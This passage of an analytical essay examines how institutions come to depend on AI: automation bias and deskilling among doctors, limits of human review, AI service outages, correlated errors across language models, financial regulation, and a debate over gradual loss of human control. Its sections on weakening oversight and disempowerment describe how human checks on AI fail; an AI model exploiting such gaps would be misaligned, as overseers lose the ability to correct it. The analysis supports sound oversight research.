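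The guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." It recommends limiting AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before an operator notices it. It also advises owners to decide beforehand how poor performance must get before a process returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Owners are also advised to send data out of the plant's network to the AI rather than give the AI a permanent way in, so that an attacker who takes over the AI can't use it to reach the controls.

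A separate safety device can do more than any of this. Suppose an AI controller lets the pressure in a boiler rise too high ten times a year, and a mechanical relief valve fails to open once in 1,000 times. The boiler then reaches a dangerous pressure about once in 100 years (10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 a year). Making the controller ten times more reliable would reduce that to once in 1,000 years. Adding a second valve that fails one time in ten would do the same, provided it fails independently of the first. If the relief system is electronic and the AI can change the pressure at which it opens, the failure rates can no longer be multiplied this way, because one error can make both the controller and the relief system fail.

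There is also a good case for using AI in industrial plants, particularly to find faults early. In the agencies' fictional example, a model predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, and the owner aims to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. This use has none of the features that make missile warning so hard. Staff have weeks to check an alarm, an unnecessary inspection does little harm, and generators fail often enough to provide records to learn from.

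Suppose an owner has 100 generators, two of which would fail in a given month. A model that catches 90% of coming failures and wrongly flags 5% of sound machines would produce about 1.8 true alarms and 4.9 false ones that month. Almost three in four alarms would be false, but the model could still be worth having if an inspection costs much less than a breakdown.

Wildfire detection in California has similar advantages. In 2023 the state's fire service began using AI to look for smoke in images from more than 1,000 cameras, with staff checking each alarm. In the first two months it found 77 fires before anyone called 911. Staff can rule out a false alarm by looking at the image, and people who see smoke still call.

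The generator example lists only the risk that the owner replaces equipment too early, not the risk that the model predicts no fault in a failing generator. The recommended monitoring might not catch this error, because it checks for unusual predictions and "no fault expected" is the usual one. As long as the owner keeps up routine inspections, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than it was without the model. But if the owner cuts inspections to save the 15%, a fault that an engineer would have found may go unnoticed until the generator breaks down.

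## Why human checking weakens with use

Routine inspections catch a fault the AI missed only if the engineers still look carefully and can still recognise a failing generator. Most institutions that use AI for important work similarly rely on a person to check the output. That person is likely to become less effective as the system improves.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in automated factories and cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the rest, so people keep the hardest work and lose the daily practice that prepared them for it. An operator who has watched a plant run itself for years may have to take over when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Monitoring is also hard, because operators must judge the decisions of a computer that was installed to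 make better decisions than they do.

Three mechanisms can weaken human checking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. *Loss of vigilance* means that a checker stops noticing errors because nearly everything they see is correct. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. The first two are hard to separate in practice. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey, cited in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), traces over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. Paying more attention doesn't help with deskilling, because the checker can no longer do the task.

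### Accepting a wrong answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale used to decide the patient's next step. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating, with group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

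| Radiologists | When the suggestion was correct | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the AI by choosing its suggestions themselves. They compared correct suggestions with wrong ones and had no comparison without AI, so part of the gap may reflect how much the correct suggestions helped. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors who use AI, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that no patient depended on the answers. The experiment shows that even very experienced radiologists can be misled, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

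*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial, tested how wrong advice from an LLM affected 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore the LLM's suggestions. For one group, the researchers put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. That group scored 14 percentage points lower than the group with error-free suggestions, which scored 84.9%, according to AI-Rx, a medical newsletter. If the score covers all six cases and the whole loss came from the three with errors, the doctors lost about 28 points on those three. The course did not make the doctors immune to wrong advice, but as Sánchez points out, they had all taken it, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

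A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may have reached it independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. The doctors who could not see it presumably matched it because difficult cases mislead both people and models. The 17-point difference between the groups could be due to chance.

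People also follow wrong advice from each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice did about equal harm whether doctors thought it came from a human expert or an AI.

### Missing errors because they are rare

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Having officials tick a box to confirm they have read a summary may work no better.

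A person who reviews summaries is busier than one who watches a dial, but finds errors about as rarely. If one summary in 200 is seriously wrong and a reviewer reads 40 a day, a bad one comes up about once a week.

The share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

e × (1 − c)

where e is the system's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose a tool gets five times better, so that e falls from 5% to 1%, while reviewers become less attentive and c falls from 80% to 30%. The share of wrong outputs then falls only from 1% to 0.7%. This is still an improvement, and even reviewers who caught nothing would leave the result no worse than before. But an institution that assumes its reviewers still catch 80% will believe that the rate is 0.2%, and may hand over work that it would otherwise have kept.

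Checkers may also relax when an AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. In the cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained unusually many AI errors, but it is the closest match to the situation of a security analyst whose triage agent has escalated nothing.

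Checking one case at a time does not reveal some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers compared its warnings with the records of 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors dealt with those alerts every day, but they had no alert to check when the model missed a case.

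### Losing the skill to check

In the mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions misled the more experienced radiologists somewhat less. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that the more advanced trainees were much less prone to automation bias. So if using AI erodes skill, it also makes people easier to mislead.

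The best-known evidence that human checking weakens with AI use comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it in some examinations but not others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

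But a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the AI's effect from anything else that changed in the same months unless it also includes similar doctors who did not get the AI. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, which may have left the doctors rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find, or exactly how the researchers selected patients.

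The patients also differed between the two periods, but the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so detection should have risen rather than fallen. However, the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before (0.063 compared with 0.062) and slightly more cancers (eight compared with six). These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. The Polish team described the study as a way to generate hypotheses when replying to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

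Two other studies did not find that using AI made doctors worse at detection without it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before they used AI, 31.5% while they used it and 30.0% after it was removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection without AI did not decline at a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors naturally improve over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

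The Norwegian and Polish results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the effect may disappear when doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian result is also imprecise. Detection among the experienced doctors went from 28.3% to 27.2%, but the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. A lasting loss of skill now looks less likely than it did in 2025, but it is still quite possible that doctors search differently while they have AI for some of their work.

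The people in these studies learned the job without AI. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The industrial AI guidance contains a similar warning about plant operators. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "never-skilling" for the medical version, in which a student who gets every list of possible diagnoses from a model may never learn to tell a heart problem from a lung problem. A three-month study of doctors who trained without AI cannot show whether this happens.

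### When "a human reviews it" stops being true

Suppose a government department uses AI to summarise 1,200 case files a day. Comparing a summary with its file takes 20 minutes, and a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading a day. The department needs

1,200 × 20 / 360 ≈ 67 reviewers

where 360 is the number of minutes in six hours. The table shows what happens if it has fewer.

| Reviewers | Minutes available per summary | Share of summaries they could check fully |
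|---|---|---|
| 67 | 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 9 | 45% |
| 10 | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 1.2 | 6% |

With ten reviewers, the department can still say that a person looks at every summary. But in three minutes, that person only has time to read the summary, not the file. They may notice a sentence that makes no sense, but they will miss an account of torture that the AI left out, because they have nothing to compare the summary with. By contrast, the officers who rejected the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 could look at the satellite and radar data themselves.

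A department would probably not plan to cut checking time. It might start with 67 reviewers for 1,200 files, then double the number of files because summaries have become quick to produce, leaving each reviewer ten minutes per file. It would also face constant pressure to speed up, because a 20-minute check would use up nearly all of the 23 minutes per case that the Home Office's tool saved.

Reviewers also need to be free to disagree with the AI. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre, suggests that an expert who overrules an AI may have to defend that choice if it turns out badly, so agreeing can seem less risky. Sánchez describes how a doctor might be legally liable either for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

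An institution can test how well its reviewers catch AI errors by comparing the number they correct with the number an audit finds. If a careful audit finds that 2% of 1,200 daily summaries are wrong, that is 24 errors a day. Reviewers who correct only three are catching at most one in eight. Sánchez proposes recording how often doctors override AI as a safety indicator, though nobody has yet validated it. A low override rate could mean that the AI is excellent or that nobody is checking, and only an audit can show which.

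### Where people with AI do better

Many trials have found that people do better with AI than without it. The largest one that Sánchez reviews randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each image. With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% less reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76), so there was no sign that relying on it made radiologists miss more cancers, though the trial did not measure deaths.

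Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials of colonoscopy in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, which found that AI helped doctors at every skill level. Harm from wrong suggestions can also be rare. It occurred in 0.2% of the AI-assisted readings in a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026).

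These results are compatible with the experiments on wrong advice, because the overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If correct advice raises accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 40, the AI helps on average as long as it is wrong in less than 20% of cases. The mammogram experiment gave wrong suggestions in 30% of its test cases and the LLM trial in half of its cases, while a good screening tool is wrong much less often.

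None of these trials shows that people with AI do better than AI alone, because none tested AI alone. Studies of LLMs often make that comparison, and their results are less favorable to people. In a trial of 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues, described by Sánchez, doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on written cases, and those without it 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI again did not clearly beat AI alone.

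*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. In the study, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, and some of them saw GPT-4's diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. GPT-4 was right in 16 cases. Those who saw its diagnoses rejected the correct ones 6% to 9% of the time, or in one to one and a half cases each. They also rejected about 70% of its four wrong diagnoses, but this helped only when they found the right diagnosis themselves, which they did too rarely to make up for the correct ones they had rejected.

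Written cases favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. Sánchez suggests another reason why people with AI do better in screening. A doctor can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, while checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested whether this explains the trial results, but Liu and colleagues cite research showing that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This suggests that a summary should link each statement to its source passage. A reviewer could then check those statements in a few minutes, but the links would not show what the summary had left out.

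### What helps people catch errors

The evidence is mixed on whether explanations, a popular remedy, improve human checking. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, only the step-by-step explanation clearly raised radiologists' accuracy, by 12.2 percentage points over working without AI. Radiologists who instead saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses accepted GPT-4's wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time, and the list did not clearly raise accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot errors.

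Their figures support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the step-by-step explanation (30%) as with a bare diagnosis (25% to 31%), though these percentages rest on only four to seven wrong answers per format. The explanation mostly made them readier to accept correct answers, and GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing doctors the model's reasoning did not reduce the harm from its biased answers. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove such harm either.

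Showing how confident the AI is could help people focus their checking on doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from the Lahore University of Management Sciences, is a randomised trial of this idea designed for 50 doctors. It combines information about the model's general accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. These signals are only as reliable as the model's confidence, which for most models was a poor guide to success in the Princeton team's airline tests. Showing high confidence in a wrong answer would probably make checking worse.

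Another approach is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Liu and colleagues describe a method of supervising trainee doctors that requires this. This also keeps the trainees in practice. But people who have already made up their minds may resist good advice as well as bad. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis but hardly helped afterwards. Everett and colleagues, however, found that AI helped in either order. Judging first also takes as long as doing the work without AI, so an institution can probably require it only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

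Planting errors in reviewers' work is one way to help them stay vigilant. Airports insert pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags, and a department could add faulty summaries to a reviewer's queue. Reviewers should spot errors more easily when they are less rare, and the department can measure how well the checking works. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 45% and 75%. Bainbridge warned against artificially making a computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, should reduce that problem. The department must also keep planted errors out of real files, to avoid repeating the 1979 training tape incident.

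To prevent deskilling, Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule work with the AI switched off and to audit doctors' performance with and without it separately. Nobody knows how much practice is enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without it. If the AI did cause the fall in detection, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent that fall, and an hour of practice a week would be unlikely to do better.

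## Shared models, outages and the loss of a fallback

Doctors who search less carefully while they have AI may well recover when they stop using it, but an institution that no longer employs anyone to do the work cannot recover so easily. When its AI system fails, the institution needs a *fallback*, meaning people, tools and procedures that can do the work instead. Institutions tend to lose their fallback gradually, often without anyone deciding to give it up.

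### How dependence builds

Suppose a security operations centre investigates 600 alerts a day, and each takes an analyst half an hour. If an analyst can do six hours of careful work a day, the centre needs 50 analysts. It buys a triage agent and at first keeps everyone, so the analysts could take over the same day if the agent failed. Over the next three years 42 of them leave, and the manager sees no reason to replace them. The remaining eight deal only with the alerts the agent escalates. If the agent fails now, they can investigate 96 alerts a day, and nobody looks at the other 504. The agent may be as reliable as when the centre bought it, so testing it again would not reveal that the centre can no longer cope without it.

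The centre also rewrites its procedures, and new analysts learn to handle the agent's reports without investigating an alert from scratch. Because alerts now take less staff time, the centre may switch on more detection rules. At 2,000 alerts a day, it would need 167 analysts to do the work without the agent, so even the original 50 could not keep up.

Past verdicts, notes and instructions accumulate in the supplier's formats. The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators internationally, and its *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) points out that a closed model may confine its users to the supplier's infrastructure. Some suppliers also bundle their services or set prices in ways that discourage customers from using anyone else's. AI agents could increase this reliance, because suppliers design them to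 connect to many of a firm's other tools.

Even switching to an equally good model takes time, because the evidence about the old model does not carry over. At 100 cases a day, the centre would need another month of testing without a failure to support a failure rate of one in 1,000.

An institution's fragility is the gap between how fast its system can fail and how fast the institution can replace it. The agent can stop within a second, while hiring and training 42 analysts to replace it might take a year. A centre with a second agent tested and ready might need an hour. Dependence can be reasonable if the gap is small. Hospitals depend completely on electricity, but they have generators that start within seconds.

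### Outages of security software, clouds and AI services

The best-known recent example of such a gap came from ordinary security software. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, its program that watches computers for attacks. A new detection rule used 21 input values, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers.

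That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the machines could not restart normally, so technicians had to delete the faulty file from them one at a time. About 99% of the affected systems were working again by 29 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its software for assigning crews could not catch up. A supplier that changes a language model for all its customers at once creates a similar risk, although a worse model would probably give wrong answers rather than crash, so people would take longer to notice.

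Most institutions reach their AI through a cloud company, which rents out computing power. On 20 October 2025 a fault in how Amazon's cloud updates its internal address records disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that a major cloud outage that month affected numerous financial firms. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, cut off many users of ChatGPT and Claude for about three hours because both of these competing services used Cloudflare.

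AI services also fail by themselves, usually for shorter periods. Claude Opus 4.6 was down for 83 minutes on 16 April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Opus 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports the suppliers' own 90-day uptime figures, 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website, which amount to about 8 and 13 hours of downtime.

On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed. The table combines times and causes from Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*.

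| Service | Start (UTC) | Recovery | What the supplier said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | After about three and a half hours for some services | There was an outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex | 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, with more errors later | A routing error |

*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that users in the United States filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that programmers who relied on AI agents had no obvious alternative, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at the same time. Users also complained about Google's Gemini, but Google did not confirm a fault.

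No supplier has confirmed a shared cause, but one is plausible for two of the three, Claude and Grok, where trouble began seven minutes apart. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, apologised to "compute partners" for the Memphis outage. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). That data centre is also in Memphis, so customers who had bought both services in case one failed may have relied on a single site without knowing it.

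The overlap between ChatGPT and Claude could easily be a coincidence. At the uptimes that Notebookcheck reports, independent outages of the two would overlap for about

0.0036 × 0.006 × 525,600 ≈ 11 minutes a year

The outages overlapped for at least 34 minutes, about as much as one would expect by chance in three years. That isn't rare enough to prove a common cause, though the effect on customers who needed one of the services that morning was the same either way.

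A model that an institution runs on its own computers would have kept working. The Financial Stability Board notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download, reduce dependence on a particular supplier for this reason. The institution would still have to buy the hardware, keep staff who can run it and test the model on its own cases.

### When the supplier withdraws a model

A supplier can also cut off a customer while its model is still working. In June 2025, Anthropic ended most of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models, which Windsurf's programming tool relied on. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company got less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan explained the decision by saying it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf looked for capacity at other companies that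 host Claude, but users on its free plan lost the models unless they supplied their own access.

Five days is more time than users get in an outage, but much less than the month it would take to test a replacement in the example above. Governments can interrupt supply too, as President Trump did when he ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Changes to a model that remains available are probably more common. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion among AI experts and financial firms about how little control firms have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. A bank may therefore be using a version of the model that it hasn't tested.

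### Why a second model is a weaker check than it seems

An institution with two models can also use one to check the other. Suppose that two checks each miss 1% of errors. If they fail independently, both miss the same error in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of cases. Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause, such as a dialect that neither model understands. The shared cause defeats both checks in 0.1% of cases, and the remaining 0.9% of misses on each side are still independent. Together they miss

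0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.11%

which is about eleven times as many. Among a million errors, about 1,080 would get past both checks instead of 100. Adding a third check hardly helps if the same cause affects it. The joint rate falls only to 0.10%, whereas three independent checks would together miss one error in a million.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models share many of their mistakes. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and 349 models' answers to another 12,032. For each pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. In the first set, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the second set, which had more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at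 random.

Models from the same company agreed more often than other models did, by about 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second, after the researchers allowed for other factors such as accuracy. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which weakens the case for pairing the two best models on the market.

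Part of the explanation may be that accurate models fail mainly on questions that have a very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which compared 37 models, traced some of the strongest agreement to flawed questions. The measure used by Kim and colleagues also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not show how often both fail and can't provide the "tenth" in the example above.

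*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) had 15 models vote on answers to questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which model was right. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, since there are only a few wrong answers to each question.

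*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, so a set of questions with many surprises would raise the correlation for people too.

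Choosing models from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), researchers expected a fact-checking model from another family to share fewer errors with the model it checked. But the errors of Google's Gemma and the larger of two Qwen models, made by Alibaba, overlapped more than those of the two Qwen models. Using a multi-stage process instead of a single model's verdict gained 10 points where errors overlapped least and 3 points where they overlapped most. The benefit came from pairing a hesitant model with a decisive one. The comparison covers only six arrangements, and the researchers call the pattern an observation, not a law.

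A less accurate model can be the better second check if it makes different mistakes from the first model. In an example from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a mixed group of models with an average accuracy of 72% answers a question correctly, while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong because nearly all its members make the same error.

People are not fully independent checks either. Family doctors in the Spanish trial often made the same mistake as an AI whose diagnosis they could not see. An institution can measure how often its checks miss the same errors on its own cases, though this takes a lot of expert work. If experts confirm 10,000 errors and two checks each miss 100 of them, both should miss about one of the same errors if they are independent. That number rises to about eleven if a tenth of each check's misses have a shared cause.

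Shared errors can also affect many institutions at once. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the difference is legitimate, since employers should agree about applicants who don't fit the job. But applying elsewhere doesn't help an applicant whom the models all misjudge for the same reason.

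### What financial authorities have found

Financial regulators have studied dependence on shared suppliers for longer than most, because the failure of one supplier could stop many banks at once. The Financial Stability Board's 2025 report uses survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions, and its most detailed numbers come from British surveys of financial firms.

| British financial firms | 2022 | 2024 |
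|---|---|---|
| AI uses that an outside company implemented | 17% | 33% |
| Share of the three most-named suppliers among all model suppliers that firms named | 18% | 44% |

The second row counts how often firms named a supplier, which is only a rough guide to how much they depend on it. In 2024, firms rated about 16% of the AI uses implemented by outside companies as highly material to their business. The report concludes that financial institutions were adopting generative AI cautiously and apparently making limited use of it in critical functions. It found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how easily a firm could replace its AI supplier. That can determine how long an outage disrupts the firm.

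AI outages already seem to affect markets. The board cites research by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price swings and the gap between buying and selling prices. This suggests that some investors were relying on ChatGPT by 2024, though it does not show that their firms lacked an alternative.

In January 2026 a committee of the British Parliament found that regulators were not doing enough about the risks of AI, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers as "critical third parties" by the end of the year, which would put them under direct supervision.

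The first four designations took effect on 13 July, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*. They cover cloud units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A bank that uses a model through one of the four clouds therefore has a supervised host, but the model's supplier may be unsupervised. Linklaters, a law firm, reported that the European Union had designated 19 technology suppliers under its own version of the regime.

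A review for the FCA, a British financial regulator, warned in July that financial firms could come to depend on a few technology companies for critical operations. Most uses of AI were still in lower-risk back-office work, according to Insurance Journal (2026), but firms were increasingly using it to handle complaints and guide investors. The Financial Stability Board notes in draft guidance that firms often extend AI from non-critical work to critical operations as they become comfortable with it. The Board asks firms with high-risk uses to plan for losing a supplier, for instance by lining up another or keeping the ability to provide the service manually.

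At a June meeting of the same British group that discussed suppliers' updates, members said that an outage could affect many firms within minutes, while correlated errors would spread slowly and might become visible only if someone compared results across firms. The minutes, which the Bank of England published in August, record members' views and not official policy. The difference matters for supervision because a bank can notice an outage by itself, but if every bank's model underrates the same kind of borrower, each bank sees only an ordinary pattern of refusals.

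### Two views of where dependence leads

Researchers disagree about whether institutions will keep this dependence under control. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. These people can strike, resign or refuse an order, which gives them influence beyond their vote. If AI does the work, an institution can carry on without them and has less reason to respond to them. Each decision to replace people with AI may be sensible, and institutions that hold back fall behind their competitors, so people could lose control without any AI system trying to take it.

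Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two of the Princeton researchers who measured the reliability of agents, take a different view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their buildings and work. Institutions are especially slow to adopt new technology where mistakes are dangerous, which leaves time to learn from failures. They expect much human work to shift towards specifying and supervising what AI does. They recommend building resilience, including by avoiding single points of failure, and warn that restricting AI to a few companies would create more such points.

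The evidence from finance mostly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view so far, since firms have kept most AI away from critical work and regulators have started to supervise cloud providers. But the share of AI uses supplied by outside companies nearly doubled in two years, and the draft guidance describes AI gradually moving into critical operations. This could be the slow, manageable spread that Narayanan and Kapoor expect or an early part of the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear, since the two would look much the same at this stage.

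Past scandals complicate the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. The Post Office and the Australian government had plenty of human staff, yet for years they ignored the people they harmed, so needing people does not guarantee that an institution answers to them. Corrections came eventually, forced largely by courts and public pressure. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that courts and elected governments are also institutions that may come to need people less.

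An institution that stops working when its AI fails still needs people, and each outage gives its managers a reason to keep some who can do the work. That reason weakens as AI becomes more reliable. Better reliability would therefore reduce the fragility described above, but it could speed up the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Their view would gain support if people found it harder to contest decisions as AI took over more of the work, for example if appeals took longer and succeeded less often even though audits found just as many errors. It would also gain support if institutions kept handing over critical work after serious failures without restoring an alternative. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would gain support if institutions responded to failures like those of 3 September by adding alternatives, and if they could still restore a service quickly without their main supplier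 as their use of AI grew. Regulators already count suppliers, but they would also have to measure how long such recoveries take.

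## Deciding how much to hand over, and when

An institution that can replace a failed AI system within an hour can risk handing over more than one that would need a year to hire people to do the work. Before handing over anything, an institution has to compare the AI with the people who do the work now, including their errors and delays.

### Comparing the expected losses

For any way of doing the work, the expected loss per case is

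p × L + D + W

where p is the chance of a serious error, L is the average cost of such an error, D is the cost of delay and W is the cost of the work itself.

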